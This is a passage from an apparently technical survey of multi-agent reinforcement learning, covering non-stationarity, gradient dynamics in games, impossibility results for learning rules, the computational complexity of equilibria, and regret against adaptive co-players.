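One remedy is to reweight the old data by how likely the co-player would be to take the same action now. An old round in which the co-player showed heads gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and one in which it showed tails gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. The weighted average of the old results is then −0.6, the correct value. This requires knowing the co-player's old and new policies, and with several co-players the ratios multiply, so a few records can dominate the average. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) reports that such corrections significantly improved independent Q-learning on a task in the video game StarCraft. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a second remedy, which is to store a "fingerprint"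 with each record, such as the training iteration or the current rate of exploration. The network takes the fingerprint as an extra input and can learn to tell the co-players' old behavior from their recent behavior.

Researchers also use a centralised critic, a network that estimates values during training and sees every agent's observations and actions. Papoudakis and colleagues say that this spares the agents unexpected changes in the dynamics. Garrido-Merchán objects that the joint policy still changes. Both points are correct. In matching pennies, the agent always loses 1 when it plays heads against tails, so a table of payoffs for each pair of actions stays correct as the players learn. But the agent must still know how often to expect tails. In a game with many states, even the value of a known combination of actions depends on how everyone will act later, which keeps changing.

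### Co-players react to the agent

A single agent can also face a changing environment. A robot's motors wear out, and the demand for a product varies with the season. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to work on single-agent problems in which a hidden context changes over time. Co-players that learn differ from worn motors because they change in response to what the agent learns. Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If one agent comes to prefer paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first reacts, and the process can continue indefinitely.

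*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) models a training run as a Markov chain whose states are joint policies. The agents play K episodes with their current policies, and each then updates its policy using those episodes. A different policy for agent i would change the episodes, and therefore its co-players' updates and every later joint policy. Between updates the co-players' policies are fixed, so each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which lasts longer when K is larger.

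An agent's co-players change in response to its own behaviour, so these changes do not average out like random noise. In matching pennies, an agent that favours heads pushes its co-player towards tails, so the reaction always works against it. In the simple coordination game, where both agents earn 10 if their choices correspond, the reaction helps. An agent that favours a0 makes b0 more rewarding for its partner, and the partner's shift to b0 then makes a0 more rewarding for the agent.

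Ignoring this dependence can make an agent perform worse as it trains. Kim and colleagues trained an agent to find a starting policy that would do well after both players' next update, in a zero-sum game where each player controls one number and the agent's payoff is the product of the two. The agent's performance got worse when the training method treated the co-player's update as unaffected by the agent, but it found a winning policy when the method included its effect on that update.

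### Climbing one function and climbing several

Many learners adjust their policies by gradient ascent. They compute how the return changes with each policy parameter, then move the parameters in the direction of steepest increase. With a single agent, a step of size η raises the return by about η times the squared length of the gradient, so if the steps are small enough, the return rises at every step until the gradient vanishes. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of guarantee the foundation of deep learning and points out that it does not carry over to games.

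Suppose that agent i has one parameter, x, and its co-player j has one parameter, y, and both take a step at the same time. The change in agent i's return is approximately

η (∂J^i/∂x)² + η (∂J^i/∂y)(∂J^j/∂y).

The first term comes from the agent's own step and is never negative. The second comes from the co-player's step and can have either sign and any size.

If both agents cooperate with probability 0.9 in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, each has an expected payoff of 2.89. One step of gradient ascent with step size η = 0.1 lowers both probabilities to 0.71. If only one agent had changed its policy, its expected payoff would have risen to 3.25. Because both changed, each gets 2.63. Further steps lead to mutual defection, where each gets 1, less than half its initial payoff, even though each agent followed the gradient of its own return at every step.

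These two learners together climb the function −p − q − pq, where p and q are the first and second agents' probabilities of cooperating. This function is neither agent's return, but its slope in p equals that of the first agent's payoff, and its slope in q equals that of the second agent's payoff. Its maximum is at p = q = 0, so the process settles on mutual defection.

In most games, the joint update is not the gradient of any function. If it were the gradient of some function f, the rate at which the x-update changes with y would equal the rate at which the y-update changes with x, because both would be the mixed second derivative of f. These rates are both −1 in the prisoner's dilemma, but they have opposite signs in matching pennies, so no such f exists for that game.

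### The spiral in matching pennies

To see what happens then, let x be twice the agent's probability of heads, minus 1, and define y in the same way for the co-player. A fair coin is 0, always heads is 1 and always tails is −1. The agent's expected payoff is xy, the co-player's is −xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of xy in x is y, and the slope of −xy in y is −x, so simultaneous gradient ascent gives

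new x = x + ηy,
new y = y − ηx.

The x-update changes with y at rate 1 and the y-update changes with x at rate −1, so the agents are not climbing any function. The squared distance from equilibrium after the step is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the two terms in 2ηxy cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), wherever the agents are.

Suppose that η is 0.1, the agent shows heads 55% of the time, and the co-player uses a fair coin, so x = 0.1 and y = 0. The co-player moves towards tails to exploit the agent's preference for heads. The agent follows it towards tails, the co-player turns back towards heads, and the agent follows again. Each lap takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from equilibrium by 37%. After about 470 steps the agent reaches the boundary, where it shows tails every time. If the agents cut off any update that would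 take a probability below 0 or above 1, they keep circling, and each swings between always showing heads and always showing tails.

Each update points along the tangent to a circle around the equilibrium, and a step along a tangent always ends outside the circle. Smaller steps end closer to the circle, but the distance from the equilibrium still grows. With η = 0.01, it doubles in about 13,900 steps. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that in all games of this form without boundaries, simultaneous updates diverge for every finite step size.

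If the agents take turns, so that the co-player responds to the new x instead of the old one, x² + ηxy + y² stays constant. The agents then circle forever at about the same distance from the origin. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses this game as a simple model of two neural networks that train against each other. It proves that simultaneous updates diverge and that alternating updates stay bounded without converging.

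In the limit of infinitely small steps, the agents follow the circle exactly. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) compares this to a frictionless mechanical system, which conserves its energy and so never comes to rest. Letcher and colleagues extend the comparison to all games with smooth returns. They take the matrix of rates at which each part of the joint update changes with each parameter, and split it into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. Most games have both parts. The agents jointly climb one function if the matrix is purely symmetric, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and circulate if it is purely antisymmetric, as in matching pennies.

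A plot of returns can hide the problem. The agent's payoff xy swings between positive and negative twice per lap and averages about zero, as it would in equilibrium, while its exploitability rises from 0.1 to 1. Garrido-Merchán shows the same effect in rock-paper-scissors with multiplicative weights, a rule that repeatedly multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's payoff. Over 2,000 steps, one agent's probability of rock drifted from 0.4 to 0.138 and a standard measure of distance from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.2, while the return stayed at zero.

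The spiral shows only that one natural rule fails in one game. Other rules converge in matching pennies, and even here the average of the policies over time can be close to the equilibrium when the current policies are not. Whether any rule converges to equilibrium in every game is a much harder question, and the answer depends on what the rule may use.

### Rules that ignore the other agents' payoffs

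*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a learning rule uncoupled if each agent's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current policies, but not on the other agents' payoffs. This restriction is natural because an agent can often see what others do without knowing their payoffs. Gradient ascent is uncoupled, but a rule that computes the equilibrium and moves every agent straight towards it is not, because the equilibrium depends on everyone's payoffs.

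Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem covers rules that run in continuous time, change smoothly with the current policies, and use neither memory nor randomness. It also requires the equilibrium to be stable enough that small disturbances die out exponentially. They present games with a single equilibrium for which every uncoupled rule of this kind fails either in the game itself or in some game with nearly the same payoffs.

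One example has three agents in a circle, each with two actions. The first agent is rewarded for choosing a different action from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. An agent gets 0 if the actions match. If they differ, it gets 1 for one of its actions and an amount close to 1 for the other, and this second amount can vary from agent to agent. If it is exactly 1 for every agent, the only equilibrium is for each agent to choose each action half the time.

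In equilibrium the third agent randomises, which it will do only if the first agent's probabilities make its two actions equally good. The first agent's equilibrium probability therefore depends on the third agent's payoffs, not on the first agent's own. Suppose the second and third agents are at 0.5 and the first is at 0.51. If the third agent's variable payoff were 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, this would be the equilibrium, and a convergent rule would have to leave the first agent where it is. An uncoupled rule for the first agent can't depend on the third agent's payoffs, so it must also leave the first agent at 0.51 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 0.5.

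The same argument applies to each agent and to every probability near 0.5. When the other two agents are at equilibrium, an agent does not correct its own error. The matrix that describes how small errors evolve therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, so here they sum to zero. Their real parts are the rates at which disturbances grow. Stability requires all of these rates to be negative, which is impossible because they sum to zero. Gradient ascent in matching pennies has the same property, because x changes at a rate of y however far x is from zero.

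The proof does not assume that the agents try to increase their payoffs. Missing information about other agents' payoffs prevents convergence, so the restriction no longer matters when an agent can work out everyone else's payoffs from its own, as in a two-agent zero-sum game.

A sequel by Hart and Mas-Colell, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a deterministic equilibrium with probability one, if the game has one. In one such rule, each agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Once the agents play an equilibrium twice in a row, they never change their actions again, and from any other situation there is some chance of getting there. But the search can be extremely slow.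 If ten agents with two actions each are all choosing at random, the chance that they play a particular equilibrium in both of the next two rounds is about one in a million.

Games without a deterministic equilibrium, such as matching pennies, need different procedures. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, note that random experimentation with a finite memory can bring play close to an equilibrium in every finite game. Garrido-Merchán adds that no uncoupled rule with finite memory makes the agents' probabilities themselves converge in every game. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that even getting close may take uncoupled procedures a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

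### Rules that use everyone's payoffs

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, removed the restriction on information. They considered rules that may use every agent's payoffs and run in continuous time or discrete steps, but must be deterministic, depend only on the current joint policy, and vary continuously with it. They proved that in one two-agent game with three actions each, no such rule converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria.

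Milionis and colleagues define convergence using chain recurrence. A joint policy is chain recurrent if the agents can return to it by following the learning rule with occasional nudges, however small the nudges must be. Joint policies that stay fixed under the rule or lie on a cycle are chain recurrent, and so are some that the agents would return to only with nudges. For the rule to converge in this sense, the chain recurrent joint policies must be exactly the equilibria.

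The equilibria of the game form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of joint policies. A rule that satisfied the requirement would continuously shrink the whole space onto this loop. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not, just as a rubber disc cannot be shrunk onto its rim without tearing. So under any rule, there are joint policies from which the agents cycle, settle somewhere other than an equilibrium, or can drift away from an equilibrium.

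Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, reassess how much this proves, emphasising that the proof relies on a degenerate game and a demanding notion of convergence, and that both are necessary. A two-agent game is degenerate if some policy that mixes k actions has more than k deterministic best responses. This takes a numerical coincidence in the payoffs, so almost all games are non-degenerate. A non-degenerate game has finitely many separate equilibria, which cannot form a loop.

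Even in the original game, whether a learning rule converges depends on how convergence is defined. One rule moves the agents from wherever they are straight towards a chosen equilibrium on the loop, slowing to a stop if they meet another equilibrium on the way. Every path ends at an equilibrium, but the rule fails the stricter test because small nudges can carry the agents around the loop and back to where they began. Biggar and colleagues describe the difference with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the agents reach an equilibrium. The distance to the chosen equilibrium is such a function, but the impossibility proof also requires the function to have the same value at all connected equilibria, and this distance varies around the loop.

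Milionis and colleagues had already shown that the straight-line rule also passes the stricter test in a non-degenerate game. Its drawback is that someone has to find an equilibrium before the agents can start moving towards it. Biggar and colleagues add a second family of convergent rules, which also need the equilibria in advance. These rules divide the space of joint policies into slabs around the equilibria, steer the agents towards the equilibrium in their current slab, and blend the directions near the borders.

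Milionis and colleagues also have a result about approximate equilibria, to which the objection about degeneracy does not apply. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy alone. In their game, these equilibria form a thickened ring around the loop, and the ring keeps its hole if the payoffs change slightly. So for suitable values of ε, up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1, there is a region of games, including non-degenerate ones, in which no rule has exactly the approximate equilibria as its chain recurrent points. This result still depends on the strict notion of convergence.

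Biggar and colleagues go beyond whether convergent rules exist and ask whether agents could compute them. They call a rule locally tractable if the work per step grows at most polynomially with the size of the game. They show that the straight-line rule can be locally tractable for all games only if P = PPAD, which would mean there is a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria in general. A single step of the rule reveals a line that contains an equilibrium, and they give a fast method for finding the equilibria on a given line. Computing one step quickly would therefore be enough to find an equilibrium quickly. For their second family, local tractability would imply another unlikely result, NP = RP, because it would provide a fast randomised test of whether a game has more than one equilibrium.

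Their Impossibility Conjecture extends this to all rules, stating that if every game has a locally tractable rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium, then P = PPAD. The conjecture is open. The known difficulty of finding equilibria does not settle it, because a rule with easy steps might need exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues prove a weaker version, that if every game has such a rule with an easily computed Lyapunov function, then PPAD equals CLS, a class contained in PPAD. They also show why a full proof may be hard to find. Unless P = PPAD, no proof can succeed by treating the rule as a black box and only querying its next step at selected points, because for some convergent rules a reasonable number of queries yields nothing useful.

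### Some games and typical games

These theorems rule out universal guarantees but give little information about how often learning fails. A rule that fails in a specially constructed game may work in the games people train agents on. Many practical learners also fall outside the theorems' assumptions because they explore at random and keep records of past play.

Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, study how common failure is among games that have a deterministic equilibrium and in which no agent is indifferent between its own actions. They use a simple uncoupled rule in which every agent, in each round, either keeps its action or switches to a best response to what the others just did, with fixed probabilities. When there are many agents with few actions each, this rule reaches a deterministic equilibrium with probability one in all but a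 small fraction of these games, and the fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result still holds, but the games on which this rule fails are rare among games of this kind.

The count gives equal weight to every possible ranking of outcomes by the agents, but the games people design for training are not a random sample. It also excludes games with no deterministic equilibrium, such as matching pennies. The result does not establish how long convergence takes, and it does not hold for games with few agents and many actions, where the share of games with the helpful structure stays below one.

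## What the dependence costs in computation and data

Even when learning converges, it can take far too long. Comparing problems of similar size, and treating planning and learning separately, helps show how much of the computation and data is due to the other agents. In planning, the designer knows the transition and reward functions and computes good policies from them. In learning, the agents must also discover these functions by playing.

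For a single agent that sees the state, planning takes little computation. A Markov decision process with 100 states and 5 actions has 5^100 deterministic policies, or about 8 × 10^69, but planning doesn't require comparing them all. One round of the update behind Blackwell's theorem takes about 50,000 multiplications, and with γ = 0.9 every 22 rounds reduce the error in the values at least tenfold. Linear programming finds the exact optimum in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough boundary between feasible and infeasible problems.

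### Solutions that exist but are hard to find

With several agents, the usual counterpart of an optimal policy is an equilibrium. Every discounted stochastic game has one, so the difficulty is in finding it. The class PPAD consists of search problems of this kind, where a solution always exists and is easy to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them.

The defining problem of PPAD is End of the Line. It involves a huge set of numbered points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program computes the points before and after any given point. One known point has an arrow out and none in, and the task is to find another point where a line starts or stops. Such a point must exist because the set is finite and the line from the known point cannot return to a point already on it. The first point has no incoming arrow,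 and each later point already has the one it is allowed. But if the points have 100-digit binary numbers, there are about 10^30 of them, and following the arrows could take almost that many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two agents that play a single round. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) shows that adding states and time does not move the problem into a harder class. The proof uses a function that takes a joint policy and shifts each agent's probabilities towards actions that would earn it more. The equilibria are exactly the joint policies that this function leaves unchanged, and finding an approximate one can be reduced to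 End of the Line, the problem that defines PPAD.

### Coarse correlated equilibria

A coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker kind of equilibrium, is much easier to find in one-shot games. A shared random device chooses a joint action and recommends to each agent its own part. No agent can gain by deciding, before seeing its recommendation, to play something else while the others follow theirs.

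In the game of Chicken, suppose the device picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both drivers swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second swerves. A driver earns 6 if both swerve, 7 if only the other swerves, and 2 if only they swerve, for an average of (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. If one driver ignores the device while the other follows it, the other still swerves two thirds of the time, so the first earns about 4.67 by either always swerving or always staying on course. This is less than 5, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The drivers never crash with the device, whereas they would crash in one round out of nine if each swerved independently two thirds of the time.

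Linear programming can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time because its conditions are linear. Each one compares two weighted sums of the unknowns, which are the probabilities of the joint actions. In a Nash equilibrium, each of these probabilities must also be a product of the agents' separate probabilities, which makes the conditions nonlinear.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that this advantage disappears in stochastic games if the policies must be stationary. Finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two agents, a discount factor of 1/2 and turn-based play, in which only one agent acts in each state. Since turn-based games have no simultaneous actions to correlate, their stationary coarse correlated equilibria are the same as their stationary Nash equilibria.

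Daskalakis and colleagues start their proof from a PPAD-complete problem about circuits. Each node of the circuit has a value between 0 and 1, and each gate imposes a rule on a few of these values. The wires may form loops, so the values must satisfy all the rules at once. They represent each node by a state in which one agent chooses between two actions, and the probability of one of these actions is the node's value. They set the rewards and transitions so that an agent gains by deviating whenever a gate's rule fails. An equilibrium of the game therefore gives a solution for the circuit.

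The result holds only for stationary policies. If policies can also depend on the number of steps played, an approximate equilibrium can be computed backwards. With γ = 1/2, everything after the first ten steps carries only 1/1024 of the total weight, so play there has little effect on the returns. Linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in each state for the tenth step, its values become part of the payoffs for the ninth, and so on back to the start. A stationary policy must act the same way whenever play returns to a state, so there is no last step to start from. In a Markov decision process, repeated updates still converge to the same values from any initial guess. In a general-sum game, however, a tiny change in the later values can switch the agents to a different equilibrium and greatly change a co-player's value. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work by Zinkevich and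 colleagues showing that value iteration cannot find stationary equilibria in general-sum games.

The coarse correlated equilibria in this proof are really Nash equilibria, but the hardness doesn't come from Nash equilibrium alone. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) shows that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete in games where the agents can correlate their actions and the equilibria need not reduce to Nash equilibria. This holds even with two actions per agent. In these games, both agents act in every state and can affect the rewards, but only one, the controller, determines how the state changes.

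Two small changes make these single-controller games easy. The first is to remove the controller's effect on the rewards. The other agents can then settle on an equilibrium separately in each state, and the controller solves an ordinary Markov decision process. The second is to let the agents use a shared random draw at the start to select a complete policy for each of them. The draw links their actions in different states, which a rule based only on the current state cannot do. Farina and colleagues show that no-regret learning finds an equilibrium of this type efficiently.

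Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, find a similar limit outside stochastic games for correlated equilibria, a stricter kind in which an agent cannot gain even by deviating after it hears its recommendation. These equilibria are easy to compute when every agent has a short list of actions, but finding one is PPAD-complete when the agents choose from large continuous sets described by linear constraints.

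### Many agents

Learning also takes more computation and data as the number of agents grows. Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions in every state, and one more agent multiplies this by five. A table of each agent's reward for each joint action has nearly 98 million entries per state, compared with five for a single agent with five actions. A learner must visit each state almost ten million times to try every joint action there once.

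Learners can avoid this growth by not estimating the value of each joint action. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) shows how to do this in two-agent zero-sum games with S states, H steps per episode, and A and B actions for the two agents. The number of episodes needed is proportional to S × A for a single agent, S × A × B for a two-agent version of Q-learning, and S × (A + B) for the paper's new algorithm, V-learning. With 100 actions per agent, V-learning reduces the last factor from 10,000 to 200. It also adds a factor of H, so it needs less data than the Q-learning version only if both agents have more than H actions. The paper also cites a lower bound that grows with S × (A + B), so no algorithm can improve much on how V-learning's data needs grow with the number of states and actions.

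V-learning keeps one value for each state and step, and no values for joint actions. In each state, every agent runs a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The algorithm's regret guarantee holds even if the payoffs change arbitrarily, so it still holds while the other agents are learning. Total regret over T visits to a state grows roughly as the square root of the product of T and the number of the agent's own actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with five actions needs about 500 visits to bring its average regret down to 0.1. Ten agents can all learn from the same 500 visits. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the size of the largest single action set, not on the product of the sizes of all the action sets.

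With more than two agents or general-sum rewards, V-learning finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is a mixture of what the agents did in many past episodes, so to reproduce it they need shared random numbers to pick the same episode to imitate. The resulting policy generally depends on the history of play as well as the current state. Daskalakis and colleagues designed SPoCMAR, an algorithm whose policies depend only on the state and the step number. The number of episodes it needs also scales with the largest action set, but the bound contains S³ and H^10.

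V-learning also does not guarantee each agent a good return while it learns. In repeated one-shot games, there are many efficient algorithms that all agents can run independently so that each agent's average regret shrinks to zero. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) shows that no efficient algorithm can do the same in stochastic games unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently. This holds even if there are only two agents with state-based policies, the game is known, and a central controller picks every policy. The proof uses the fact that a run of T episodes without regret amounts to a coarse correlated equilibrium that mixes only T pairs of independent policies, and it extracts a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game from this short mixture. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes needed grows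 exponentially with the number of agents, however much computing power they have.

### Teams with private observations

All of these results assume that every agent sees the state. In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the agents share one reward, but each receives its own partial observations and cannot pass them on. Planning in this model is harder than finding an equilibrium in the games above, even though the agents have no conflict of interest and a designer can plan for all of them in advance.

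A single agent with partial observations can summarise its history as a probability for each possible current state, which is all it needs to choose well. An agent in a team must also anticipate its partners' actions, which depend on observations it has not seen. The designer therefore has to choose an action for every possible history of every agent, and these choices affect each other. With two possible observations per step, an agent that acts ten times can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 histories. If it has two actions to choose from each time, it has 2^1023 deterministic policies, and two such agents have 2^2046 joint policies.

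Bernstein, Zilberstein and colleagues proved in the early 2000s that this problem is NEXP-complete even with two agents, when the number of steps is fixed in advance. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time to check. Checking can take that long here because the table of actions can itself be exponentially long. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the hardest problems in the class, including this one, have none either.

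If the agents could share their observations immediately, they would form a single agent with a partially observable problem. Garrido-Merchán describes an exact reduction to a single-agent problem that works without communication. The state in that problem is a probability distribution over the hidden states and the agents' joint histories. The reduction still takes a lot of computation, since two agents with two possible observations each per step have 4^9 = 262,144 joint histories after nine steps. It also requires the transition and observation probabilities, so it is mainly useful for planning.

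### Learning against one fixed co-player

Equilibria are one standard of comparison. A single learner that faces a co-player it does not control can use regret instead, its shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight. After K episodes this is

Regret(K) = max over π of Σ [J^i(π, π^-i_k) − J^i(π^i_k, π^-i_k)],

where the sum runs over the episodes k and the maximum over a chosen set of policies.

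*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) illustrates regret with rock-paper-scissors. The co-player shows rock for the first half of K rounds and paper for the second half. An agent that plays the equilibrium scores 0 on average. Its regret is K/2, because always showing paper would have won every round of the first half and tied the rest. An agent that notices the pattern can do better than any fixed choice by showing paper first and switching to scissors soon after the co-player changes.

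In one-shot games repeated over K rounds, standard algorithms keep total regret to about the square root of K, so the average per round tends to zero. Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve anything similar in all stochastic games, even if the co-player never changes its policy, because that policy may depend on the history of play. Such a co-player can imitate any partially observable problem. After each of the agent's actions, the co-player selects the next visible state with the probabilities that the hidden process would have produced, given the history so far. A hidden process with 2 actions and 3 observations becomes a game with 9 visible states and episodes twice as long.

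A game that works like a combination lock shows why learning can take so many episodes. The co-player has a secret sequence of 20 actions, each either left or right, and rewards the agent at the end of an episode only if the agent played the entire sequence correctly. The co-player remembers whether every action so far in the episode has been correct, but the visible state doesn't reveal this. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences and each episode tests one, so the agent needs about half a million episodes on average to find the fixed policy that wins every time. In general, matching the best fixed policy in a game with H steps per episode can take about 2^H episodes, even if the game has only a handful of states and actions. A faster computer does not help, because a failed episode rules out only one sequence.

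The same lock would be equally hard for a single agent if the state were hidden, but a co-player can make it this hard in a small game whose state is fully visible. If the co-player's policy depended only on that state, the agent would face an ordinary Markov decision process, and the number of episodes needed would grow only as a power of H. But a co-player without memory can also make learning this hard. Liu and colleagues describe one that picks at random, before each episode, from H policies that depend only on the current state and step. The agent does not know which policy it is facing, and the bound is still about 2^H/H episodes, or 52,000 at H = 20.

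The result changes if the co-player reveals its policy after each episode. The agent can then work out how its other policies would have done against the policy it has just faced. In the lock example, it would learn the combination after one attempt. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm for this setting whose regret against the best policy that depends only on the state and step grows as the square root of K. However, the exponential bound applies again if the agent has to match the best history-dependent policy and the co-player draws on a large set of policies. Even when the data suffice, computation remains an obstacle.

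Bai and colleagues had already shown that learning a best response to a fixed, history-dependent co-player is computationally at least as hard as learning parity with noise. That problem, which researchers believe is intractable, is to identify a hidden subset of bits from unreliable reports of whether their sum is odd or even. In two-agent zero-sum games, learning an equilibrium with both sides running the algorithm can therefore be easier than learning a best response to one fixed opponent.

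### Counting the co-player's reaction

Policy regret corrects the defect of ordinary regret that tit-for-tat exposed earlier, by counting how the co-player would have reacted. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, describe the co-player by functions f_t, which give its policy in episode t as a response to all the agent's policies so far. Policy regret after T episodes is

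max over π of Σ [J^i(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − J^i(π^i_t, f_t(π^i_1, …, π^i_t))].

In the first term, the co-player responds to an agent that has used π from the beginning. The agent that cooperated with tit-for-tat for ten rounds had a regret of 20. If the alternatives are constant cooperation and constant defection, its policy regret is 0, because constant defection against tit-for-tat would have earned 14, less than the agent's 30.

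Although policy regret is a better measure, keeping it low can be impossible. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that against co-players with unlimited memory, every learner can suffer policy regret that grows in proportion to T. Grim trigger and its opposite, the co-player that rewards an opening defection forever, show how this happens. An agent that opens with defection against grim trigger earns at most T + 4 over T rounds, while constant cooperation would have earned 3T. Opening with cooperation against the other co-player loses even more, and in neither case can the agent undo its first move.

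Even when the co-player's memory is limited, the data needed can be exponential if its way of responding may change from one episode to the next. If it responds to the agent's recent policies by a fixed rule, the agent may still have to test every policy, because each could provoke a completely different response. With 2 actions, 3 states and 5 steps, there are 2^15 = 32,768 deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a consistency condition, which requires the co-player to respond similarly to similar policies. The agent can then generalise from the responses it has seen, and their algorithms keep policy regret to about the square root of T.

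### Which assumptions still hold

Some of these results are unconditional, and others depend on unproved beliefs about which problems are hard.

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Stationary equilibria in which no agent can gain from any starting state (Daskalakis and colleagues, Farina and colleagues) | Some PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm |
| The same at a fixed accuracy, with gains averaged over starting states | The assumption above and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture |
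| No efficient no-regret learning in known games (Foster and colleagues) | As in the first row for two agents with state-based policies; for three agents with any policies, randomised algorithms must fail too |
| Learning a best response to a fixed co-player (Bai and colleagues) | Learning parity with noise is hard |
| Team planning with private observations | None |
| The bound of about 2^H episodes (Liu and colleagues) and the lower bounds on policy regret (Nguyen-Tang and Arora) | None |

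The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture states that the problem for circuits like those in the proof by Daskalakis and colleagues remains PPAD-hard even if a small fixed share of the gates may fail. A few gates can fail when gains are averaged over starting states, because an equilibrium can then leave large gains available in a few states. OpenAI announced a proof by an unreleased model in October 2026, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that this is the conjecture's original, more demanding form. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) had already proved that the versions for different kinds of circuit are equivalent, including the kinds that Daskalakis and colleagues and Farina and colleagues use. If the proof holds, the result in the second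 row of the table needs only the assumption in the first row. Anagnostides and colleagues, who published in the same month, still treat the conjecture as a hypothesis.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, was refuted in the same month. OpenAI announced that its models had produced the proof, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026), and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof was machine-checked. No row of the table depends on this hypothesis. The Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD is a separate hypothesis about the problem End of the Line. Assuming this second hypothesis, *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) shows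 that for some fixed accuracy, finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-agent game with n actions each takes roughly n^(log n) time. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than an exponential.

The new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute Rubinstein's assumption about PPAD. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that these algorithms reduce the exponent in the running time only by a modest factor, which the assumption already allows. A much faster 3-SAT algorithm would refute it, because End of the Line can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem of similar size.

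One theorem shows that the problem remains hard even when an approximate answer is enough. With payoffs between 0 and 1, polynomial-time algorithms can find joint policies in which no agent can gain more than about 0.31 by changing only its own policy in a two-agent game, or 0.5 in a three-agent game. But under the hypothesis for PPAD, for every bound on this gain below the trivial value of 1, there is a fixed number of agents at which no polynomial-time algorithm can meet the bound in all games.

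The most basic assumption, that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, is unproven but widely believed. Cryptographers have derived it from assumptions about the security of encryption. One of these derivations also used the Exponential Time Hypothesis and is no longer supported, but others do not need that hypothesis.

### Worst cases and typical cases

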